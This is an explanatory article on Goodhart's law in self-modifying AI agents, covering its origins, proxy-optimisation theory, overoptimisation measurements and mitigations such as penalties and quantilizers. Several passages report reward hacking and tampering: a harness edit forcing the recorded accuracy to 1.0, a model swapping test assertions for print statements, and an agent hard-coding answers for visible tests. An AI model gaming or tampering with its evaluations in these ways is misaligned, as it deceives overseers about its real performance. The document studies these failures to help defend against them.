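# Goodhart's law in self-modifying agents: how optimising a proxy corrupts sensors, actions, evaluators and update rules

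## What is Goodhart's law, and which parts of a self-modifying agent can it affect?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people or machines optimise it. For example, exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until schools start teaching to the exam. The law began as a remark about monetary policy and is now applied in education, management and machine learning. It has a particular bearing on self-modifying agents, which are computer systems, nowadays mostly built around large language models, that can change their own code, tests, weights or learning procedure. Such an agent uses measurements to decide which changes to keep, and it can also change some of those measurements.

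### Origins

The name comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who coined the phrase at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks had begun to guide policy by monetary aggregates, which are measures of the total money in an economy, to try to control inflation. Each bank chose the aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with national income. Britain adopted its new approach in 1971, and Goodhart called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in his conference paper, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984).

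By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018) reports that the worst breakdowns came in the very aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. An oil shock and a property boom and bust might have explained a general weakening, but Goodhart was struck by this pattern. It led him to remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for control. The 2018 text is a first-person account, evidently by Goodhart, that a central-banking blog reposted without giving its origin. It describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on a few observations, without deeper analysis. The law is therefore an informal one, roughly like Murphy's, and other people later worked out the mechanisms behind it.

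The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) dealt with the spread of audit through British universities. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's and also stronger, since he described only a tendency. The psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar principle, now known as Campbell's law: the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the process it monitors.

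### Goal, proxy and optimisation pressure

Much of the later vocabulary comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The paper starts from a goal, G, which is what the designers want, expressed as a number for each possible state of the system. Designers can seldom compute G, so they act on a proxy, M, which they can compute. The error is M − G.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours high values of M. In the simplest form, a cut-off, the process keeps every state in which M reaches some threshold c and discards the rest. Raising c increases the pressure, as does picking the best of 1,000 candidates instead of the best of ten, or training a system further from its starting behaviour.

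On one definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy M causes its statistical relationship with the goal G to collapse. The proxy may have matched the goal in every case anyone had checked, which is usually why people chose it.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which this collapse can happen, and call them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

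Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind. Selecting for a high proxy value selects for a high goal value, but also for a large error that makes the proxy overstate the goal. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the method has some merit, but anyone who expects the general trend to hold as strongly for the chosen team will predictably be disappointed.

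A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let M = G + e, where the goal G and the error e are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of M is then 2 and the covariance of G with M is 1, so the expected goal for a given score m is

E[G | M = m] = Cov(G, M) / Var(M) × m = m/2.

Symmetry gives the same answer: G and e have identical distributions, so each accounts for half of their total on average. A candidate that scores 4 therefore has a true value of 2 on average, and the other 2 points are error. The true values of candidates with that score have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a true value of 4 is nearly three standard deviations above the average. With a noisier proxy, less of the score reflects true value. If the error has variance 3, only a quarter of the score does, and a candidate that scores 4 has a true value of 1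 on average.

Selecting from more candidates widens the gap between the winner's proxy score and its true value. In the equal-variance case, the top-scoring candidate out of ten has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1, while the top scorer out of 1,000 averages about 4.6 and 2.3. The overstatement roughly doubles, but so does the true value, so picking the top scorer is still the right choice. Regressional Goodhart on its own is therefore fairly benign, at least with normal errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with heavier-tailed errors, the true value can fall as the proxy rises among the top scores.

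The standard remedy is to shrink each score towards the average before believing it, as the factor of one half does here, which gives what statisticians call a Bayes estimate. This removes the disappointment but does not always lead to a better choice, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. In other cases the estimate can improve the choice by changing the ranking. Demski and Garrabrant consider a proxy that equals the goal plus or minus 10 with even odds, where the goal itself has variance 1. A reading of 10.3 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.3, and a reading of −9.2 means 0.8, so the lower reading marks the better option. Calculating the estimate requires knowing how the errors are distributed. In realistic cases the calculation is often intractable, and its answer is reliable only if the assumed distribution resembles the real one.

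In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes this happens because the model is too simple. A straight line may fit the observed cases well because the curved terms are tiny there, but selecting for high predictions moves towards cases where the curved terms dominate. In other cases the process itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. In software, a shorter running time usually goes with better code among ordinary programs, but the program with the shortest running time exits at once without doing anything. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and find the extremal kind more alarming because weak optimisation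 may give no sign of it.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, people carry umbrellas when rain is likely, but carrying one does not make it rain. Similarly, a teacher who alters the marks raises M without improving learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate an answer, may learn to score longer answers more highly. Optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

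Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with goals of its own. The usual example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Goodhart himself returned to this form of the law in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data and publishes it. The people it scores then adjust their own data to their advantage. If the cost of shifting an input by an amount a is ca²/2, a person facing a weight b on that input will shift it by b/c, and the prediction rises by b²/c though nothing about the person has changed. Inputs with large weights attract the most manipulation. The statistician must know c to subtract the whole bias in advance, and even then people still bear the cost of manipulating their data, although it no longer deceives anyone.

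Manheim and Garrabrant also derive a version without incentives from Campbell's law. Suppose a regulator selects on M = G + X, where X is an error, and another agent with a goal H filters the options beforehand. X and H are both scattered evenly around zero. The agent keeps options in which the product of H and X is large. This filter alone doesn't help the agent, because two very negative numbers also have a large product. But the regulator then picks options with high M, which tend to have high X, and in the filtered pool a high X comes with a high H, so the regulator's selection also favours the agent's goal. Any process that screens proposals before somebody else scores them could have this effect.

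Demski and Garrabrant argue that adversarial effects can arise even in a system with a single designer, because a large enough search space of programs is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies, whether or not anyone put them there. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not consider such effects because its models were not powerful enough to produce them, and it warned that its results might not hold for models that were. Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that as optimisation grows stronger, Goodhart effects appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If they are right, finding no problems under weak optimisation is little evidence that none will appear under strong optimisation.

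### The loop of a self-modifying agent

Recent surveys describe self-improving agents in similar terms. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a foundation model and a harness, the code around the model that runs it, gives it tools and memory, and records its results. A further mechanism, the Improver, proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and can itself be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats self-improvement as an update to either the model's weights or its scaffold, the paper's term for the harness. Harness updates are quicker and easier to reverse than weight updates, which consolidate gains across many tasks.

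The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Practical successors such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which maintains a pool of coding agents, rely on test scores instead of proofs, so Goodhart's law can affect them.

A coding agent that repairs software faults can illustrate these parts. A language model with fixed weights writes the repairs, and the agent can edit its own harness. The designers want an agent that can repair whatever faults its users bring. Their proxy is the number of practice tasks, out of 100, in which the repaired program passes its tests.

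1. The sensor supplies information about what happened. Here it is a test runner, which executes the tests on each repaired program and writes the passes and failures to a log. The rest of the system has no other evidence about the repairs.
2. The evaluator turns that information into a score. A short script reads the log, counts the tasks passed and saves the total, say 50.
3. The update rule changes the agent in response to scores. The harness gives the model the log, the score and the harness's own source code, with a request for an improvement. The model writes an edit, perhaps a new routine for searching large files. The edited agent is the candidate, and the current version is the incumbent.
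4. The acceptance gate decides whether to keep the edit. The candidate attempts the same 100 tasks, and the gate compares the two totals. If the candidate passes 58, it becomes the new incumbent.
5. The next action comes from the new incumbent. It takes on the next batch of work with its edited harness, the test runner logs the results, and the cycle starts again.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) divides the cycle slightly differently, into execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation. Listing recording and propagation separately is useful because even when a script computes a score correctly, the harness can save the wrong number or pass the wrong version on to the next round.

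Goodhart's law applies to this loop even when every part works as its designers intended. Suppose, for simplicity, that each task is an independent coin toss for both versions. A total out of 100 then has a standard deviation of 5, and the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of about 7. The gain from 50 to 58 is barely more than that. If the model proposes forty edits and the gate keeps the one with the best total, a good part of the winning margin will be luck, as in the calculation with m/2. Some of the rest may be a real improvement on these 100 tasks that doesn't help with the faults that users bring.

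### What self-modification adds

In ordinary machine learning, the test set, the scoring code and the training procedure sit outside the model, which cannot alter them, though they may be poor measures. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, acts on it only through the controller, and can treat himself as unchanging. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same kind of pieces as everything else in it. The coding agent is in Emmy's position because its harness is a set of files, as are the scoring script and the log.

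Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a harness change that consists mostly of harmless edits. Two of its lines overwrite the overall accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it to disk. In the example above, the harness would record an agent that passed 58 tasks as having passed all 100, even though its repairs were no better. A reviewer skimming the many sensible edits could easily miss those two lines.

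If the gate uses the saved score, it accepts the altered version, and all that version's descendants inherit the two lines and record the same 1.0. The gate can then no longer select on merit. It will accept any later candidate if it allows ties, but if it requires a strictly higher score, it will reject them all and leave the agent stuck at the faulty version.

Self-modification differs from a single round of optimisation because each iteration builds on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues stress that later iterations inherit the harness components that the loop retains, so integrity failures can accumulate and compound. Manheim and Garrabrant had noted the general pattern in a footnote on evolutionary selection, where each generation comes from the states that survived the previous one.

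How much harm an inherited error does depends on where it is stored. Luck in a single test run isn't stored in the agent, so testing the new incumbent again removes the overstatement on average, though candidates will still face too high a bar if the gate keeps comparing them with the stored 58. A fit to the quirks of the 100 practice tasks is part of the code, so later versions inherit it. Rerunning the same tasks will never expose it, but new tasks will. An altered scoring script is worse than either, because later versions inherit it and it scores the new tasks too. Catching it requires measuring the agent with instruments that the agent cannot edit.

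Not every edit to a measuring part is suspect. An agent that fixes a flaky test or a log that drops lines makes its own scores more accurate. Wang and colleagues built their dataset around the difficulty of telling such repairs from harmful edits. They planted pairs of edits in real records of self-improving systems. The edits in each pair have the same location and apparent purpose, but only one is harmless, so an edit's location is not enough to show that it is harmful. Their classification also does not depend on intent. It compares the state of the code before and after the change, so accidentally saving the wrong number counts the same as doing it deliberately.

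### Reward hacking and reward tampering

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes reward hacking from reward tampering. It places reward hacking among the problems in which an agent gets unintended reward for any reason. Reward tampering is narrower and covers only cases where the agent inappropriately influences the process that produces the reward, so gaming an intact reward function does not count. The paper divides tampering by whether the agent interferes with the reward function or with the information that function receives. In the loop above, these are evaluator tampering and sensor tampering.

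The coding agent could do all of this. Suppose the task is to repair a function that should square a number, and the tests cover only 3 and 7. A repair that returns 9 for 3, 49 for 7 and nothing for any other number will pass. The test runner works, the log is accurate and the script counts correctly, so this is reward hacking without tampering. If the agent edits the test runner to skip failing tests, the log becomes false and the agent has tampered with a sensor. If it sets the recorded accuracy to 1.0 whatever the results, it has tampered with the evaluator.

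Current usage is looser. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers trained a coding model by reinforcement learning and gave it write access to its own tests. The model replaced the assertions, the lines that fail when an answer is wrong, with print statements that always succeed. The paper calls this reward hacking, which fits the broad definition, but it is also tampering. Whether the model tampered with a sensor or an evaluator depends partly on how we classify the tests. They are a sensor if a separate script does the scoring, and part of the evaluator if their result is the score.

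The distinction matters because the two failures need different remedies. More varied tests will catch the function that works only for 3 and 7, but they won't help with a script that always records 1.0. Locking the script prevents that edit but doesn't fix the fake squaring function. *From Rebound to Remedy* remarks that restricting a model's permissions on its tests is generally simpler than intervening on its internal workings, which is surely right for an ordinary coding assistant. The same restriction is a greater sacrifice for a self-modifying agent because it improves by editing its harness, so the designers must decide which files it may not edit.

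### Matching parts to variants

The four mechanisms are only a rough guide to where problems can arise in the loop, because the categories are disputed. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional effect hardly seems to be what the original law was about. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes a different classification of the causes. Demski and Garrabrant are unsure where tampering belongs. An agent that seizes control of its reward might be an extremal case, since the highest scores lie among such outliers, or a causal one, since the intervention breaks a correlation, or a fifth kind. The table below therefore lists the usual variants for each part of the loop, but any variant can affect any part, and several often occur together.

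| Part of the loop | Variants that typically affect it | How this might look in the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Causal, adversarial | An edit makes the test runner skip failing tests, so the log shows only passes |
| Evaluator | Causal, extremal, adversarial | An edit fixes the saved accuracy at 1.0; or a repair earns full marks for a kind of output that the script's author never foresaw |
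| Update rule | Regressional, extremal | The harness learns to favour the kind of edit that happened to precede a lucky run, or one that helps only on the practice tasks |
| Acceptance gate | Regressional, adversarial | The gate keeps the luckiest of forty candidates, or one that behaves well only during the comparison |
| Next action | Extremal, causal | The agent writes repairs that return the expected answers for the tested inputs and fail on all others |

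## How far can a fixed proxy be optimised before the goal suffers?

Suppose the designers lock the coding agent's test runner, log and scoring script. The agent can still rewrite the rest of its harness, but it can raise its score only by producing different repairs. Goodhart's law still applies, because the locked score M is not the goal G. How far the agent can optimise M without harming G depends on the distribution of the error M − G and on how far the agent strays from the behaviour for which M was a good guide to G.

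### The tail of the error

In the earlier calculation with normal errors, the top scorer's true value was only half its score, but that true value still rose as the number of candidates grew. This mild result depends on the normal distribution's light tail (the tail is the part containing rare, extreme values). A distribution has a light tail if the chance of exceeding x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly than any exponential. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws, while a variable whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ does so once in a thousand.

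A very high proxy score requires a high goal value, a large error or some of each. If both are normally distributed, the most likely explanation is that both are fairly high. If the error has a much heavier tail than the goal value, the most likely explanation is a single extreme error, and the top scorer is probably about average on the goal.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how the expected goal changes as selection gets stricter, for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error. With an exponential error, the borderline case, the expected goal rises up to a point and then stays flat. With a power-law error, it rises, drops sharply and ends up back at the average for unselected candidates, because once the cut-off is very high, a candidate with a goal of 1 is hardly more likely to clear it than one with a goal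 of 0.

As G falls, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers turns negative. A candidate with goal value g needs an error of at least m − g to reach a cut-off m. When errors follow a power law, those that exceed a high threshold tend to do so by an amount proportional to the threshold. Candidates with lower G need larger errors, so those that are selected tend to exceed the cut-off by more, and the highest scores tend to go to the selected candidates with the lowest G.

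"Weak" and "strong" describe how bad the effect is, but two papers define them differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look mainly at the expected value of the goal and add a benign category.

| Effect | El-Mhamdi and Hoang: correlation of M and G among top scorers | Majka and El-Mhamdi: expected goal as the cut-off rises |
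|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not a separate category | Approaches its maximum, although the correlation fades to zero |
| Weak | Near zero | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Negative | Falls to its minimum |

The power-law example is strong in the first sense but only weak in the second, because the goal returns to its average rather than its minimum. The normal-distribution example is benign.

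El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rough limit on safe selection when the goal is bounded and the error has a heavy tail. If M and G have correlation ρ across all candidates, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Keeping only the best of forty proposed edits would require a correlation of about 0.9997. These figures are for a bad case. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes a better guide among the top scorers. An example is a search for a few brilliant ideas with modest measurement error.

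These results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is often false. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. Let the goal have variance a, the error variance b, and their covariance be c. If both are normal, then for a high cut-off m

E[G | M > m] ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the familiar m/2. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error (a > b), which guarantees that the coefficient is positive, and conclude that dependence leaves the effect benign. Without that assumption, the coefficient can be negative. For example, when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the errors are large and favour bad candidates. The coefficient is then −1/4, so the goal falls steadily as the proxy rises, even though the tails are light.

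The result is worse in their heavy-tailed example, where candidates with goal values near zero have the largest errors, so selection drives the expected goal down to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, the decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter, because of how the example ties the error to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal.

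Feedback can cause such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its suggestions are. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version by the true goal scored 56,539 on that goal, while the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on it.

### Proxies that never mislead

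*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise definition of a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy is hackable if one policy can have a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable, and an acceptance gate that kept only candidates scoring higher on it could never make the agent worse.

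Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans or skips each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value depends on how large they are. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

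Even the safe cases stop being safe once the robot can act at random. For example, suppose the proxy ignores the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, has an expected proxy reward and true reward of 0.5 each. The proxy ranks this above cleaning only the kitchen every day, which has a proxy reward of 0 but a true reward of 1.

The general result holds because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each frequency is multiplied by the reward for that action, and the products are added up. When two linear functions increase in different directions, some small change always raises one and lowers the other. An agent can make that change if it can choose any policy, including ones that choose actions at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem that,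 on such a set of policies, an unhackable proxy either ranks all policies exactly as the goal does or gives them all the same score.

The conditions are less strict for finite sets of policies. The 2026 paper corrects a second theorem from Skalse and colleagues, which guarantees that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies, provided that their frequencies do not all lie on one line. A gate that chooses among a finite set of programs could in principle use such a proxy, but it would be hard to find, since checking that a proxy is unhackable requires knowing how the goal ranks the programs.

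The definition is demanding partly because a single bad pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if no realistic search would move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues accept that this is conservative, but defend it because the path of a deep-learning search is hard to predict. They also show that considering only policies with nearly optimal proxy scores does not remove the problem. A hackable proxy may still be useful when optimised moderately, and finding out how far it can be optimised before the goal suffers requires examining the path the search takes.

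### Why the goal first rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy geometrically, as a point whose coordinates are the policy's action frequencies. The achievable points form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The true reward and the proxy are each a direction in this space, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction until it meets a face, then along that face in whichever direction raises the proxy most.

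If the angle is below 90 degrees, the first stretch from a point inside the solid must raise the true reward too. Each time the path meets a new face, it turns, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each turn also takes the path further from the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, so the proxy rises less per unit of distance and a fall in the true reward becomes more likely as the optimisation continues.

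In a toy example, raising the proxy first helps the goal and then hurts it. Suppose the coding agent chooses an amount x of real repair work, up to 1, and an amount y of special-casing for the practice tests, up to 3. The proxy is x + y and the goal is x − y/2. Starting from zero, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase x and y equally. At x = 1, y = 1, the goal has risen to 0.5. Because x is now at its limit, the agent can raise the proxy only through more special-casing. When y reaches 3, the proxy has doubled from 2 to 4 and the goal has fallen to −0.5.

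Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. If the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most θ, a step cannot lower any goal within that angle as long as it lies within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction. So training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum. In the toy example, θ is about 72 degrees and sin θ is about 0.95. The first stretch achieves the full gain and the second only 0.71 of it, so the rule stops training at the corner, just before the goal starts to fall.

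The rule can stop optimisation too early because it guards against every goal within the given angle of the proxy. If the designers had wanted y − x/2, which is at the same angle on the other side of the proxy, stopping at the corner would have given them 0.5 instead of 2.5.

The experiments show the same trade-off. Karwowski and colleagues trained on proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, and obtained 30,400 results. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of them. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated their proxies, so it is not an estimate for real systems. The stopping rule needs a trustworthy value for θ. If the true angle is larger than the value used, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

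### Over-optimisation curves from 2022

The best-known measurements for language models are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used GPT-3-era models and two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training uses the reward model's scores to update the language model's weights.

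To compare levels of pressure, they measured how far the new policy had moved from the original one by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the true reward followed

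R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where the original policy scores 0 and the constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The constant α governs the early gains and β the later losses. Under best-of-n the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 answers, while losing all the gain would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n therefore tends to run out of budget before it does much harm. Reinforcement learning has no such brake, because each step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

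Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 human-style comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies did not reach the peak earlier, but the researchers tried only two sizes.

The "true" reward in these curves came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, used because human ratings were too expensive. This model also labelled the training data for the proxies, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The curves therefore show how a smaller model's scores diverge from a larger one's. They don't measure errors that both models share, or differences between what raters choose and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods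 that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also used a model, GPT-4, to measure quality.

The curves matter for whether designers can know when to stop optimising. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. They base this on the tail results rather than a new theorem, and their argument is most convincing where the goal cannot be measured at all. Gao and colleagues, however, chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They could do this only because they had a gold standard to fit the formula to.

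### Visible and hidden tests in 2026

A more recent measurement uses coding agents, with tests in place of reward models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. A hidden set checked combinations of the same features, which the specification also required. The gap between the two pass rates measures how much the visible score overstates the program's quality.

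Nearly every agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests, including agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden scores. Gaps also grew with task size. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap widened by about 27 percentage points, though the fit is loose (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

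In one run, where the task was to write a C compiler, a search reduced performance on the goal by selecting on the proxy. At one stage the agent had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and returned outputs computed beforehand with an existing compiler. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because it selected by visible score, using an evaluator that nobody had tampered with.

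Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked alone but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its separate handlers could not share information about columns and joined tables. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores a "reward hacking gap", but part of it may reflect the difficulty of combining features. The gap can also grow while an agent improves on the hidden tests, if its visible score improves faster.

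More search did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse with more steps. Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the gap on the SQL task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler and made little difference on several other tasks. Better tests help an agent that could do the work but had no reason to, and are less useful when the work is beyond the agent's ability.

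### Penalties for straying

Early stopping limits how long the optimisation runs. Another approach is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly maximise the expected proxy reward minus a constant times the KL divergence from the original, or base, policy. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty had the same effect as early stopping and gave no better true reward at a given divergence, though the researchers cautioned that the result might depend on their settings.

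*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when errors have heavy tails. Suppose the base policy produces an answer scoring above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves the same way, except that 1% of its answers score at least 1,000. Its average score rises by about 10, while its divergence from the base policy is only about 0.15. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores at least a million, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence is about 0.0003. The policy's proxy reward can therefore rise by any amount with almost no divergence, and because nearly all its answers are unchanged, its true quality need not improve.

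The trick doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of scoring above t is e^−t, each of the two changes has a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error and the goal are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can make the expected goal arbitrarily large. They call a policy "catastrophic" if its true value is no better than the base policy's, so the word refers more to wasted optimisation than to active harm.

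Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found little that could be exploited. Using the best example in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a divergence of over 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality. A score with a fixed maximum, such as tests passed out of 100, cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, which rules out this particular failure. Such a score can still be badly wrong, as it was for the lookup-table compiler.

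Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty, based on a weaker requirement for a good proxy than unhackability. The proxy need only have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, even if some strange way of driving would raise average speed without shortening the commute.

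Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average squared proportional change in how often each situation and action occurs. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it, and a new policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most √χ². It follows that

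true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

Suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 4. The penalty term is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so a proxy gain of 1.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 1 doesn't guarantee any true gain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this method, gives the same penalty weight, √(1 − r²), scaled by the proxy's standard deviation. This weight is the sine of the angle whose cosine is r, so the method is close to the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, with distance measured relative to the base policy.

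The chi-squared penalty also blocks the heavy-tailed trick, because the policy that gives extreme answers 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000. Laidlaw and colleagues achieved higher true reward by penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches than by penalising changes in its choice of actions, the usual method. Their tests covered traffic control, pandemic response, blood-glucose regulation and a language model.

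The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate of r, which requires some way to measure the goal on the base policy's behaviour. It also no longer holds if the new policy does something the base policy never does, because χ² is then infinite. This seriously limits its use for a self-modifying agent, whose best changes may well involve doing things it has never done.

### Ensembles and quantilizers

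An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and uses the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. Averaging reduces errors that the models make separately but not those they share. If k models each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. When ρ is 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. In the earlier example of picking the best of 1,000 candidates, averaging these five models instead of using one would raise the winner's average true value from 2.3 to about 2.6.

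Taking the lowest score is stricter, because a bad candidate must then be overrated by every model. It still fails if all the models have learned the same mistake, such as that longer answers are better. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies to weaken Goodhart effects, but leave this to future work. Gao and colleagues mention that reward models tend to be substantially correlated, which limits how much an ensemble of similar models can help.

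A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, doesn't choose the highest-scoring option at all. It takes the options that a trusted base policy would produce, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. Therefore, for any kind of harm, however poorly the proxy measures it,

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base policy.

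Suppose one in 100,000 of the coding agent's ordinary edits would destroy a user's data. The chance that the chosen edit does so is at most one in 1,000 with q = 0.01, and at most one in 10,000 with q = 0.1. The bound holds even if the proxy ranks the destructive edits highest, and it requires no assumption about tails or correlations.

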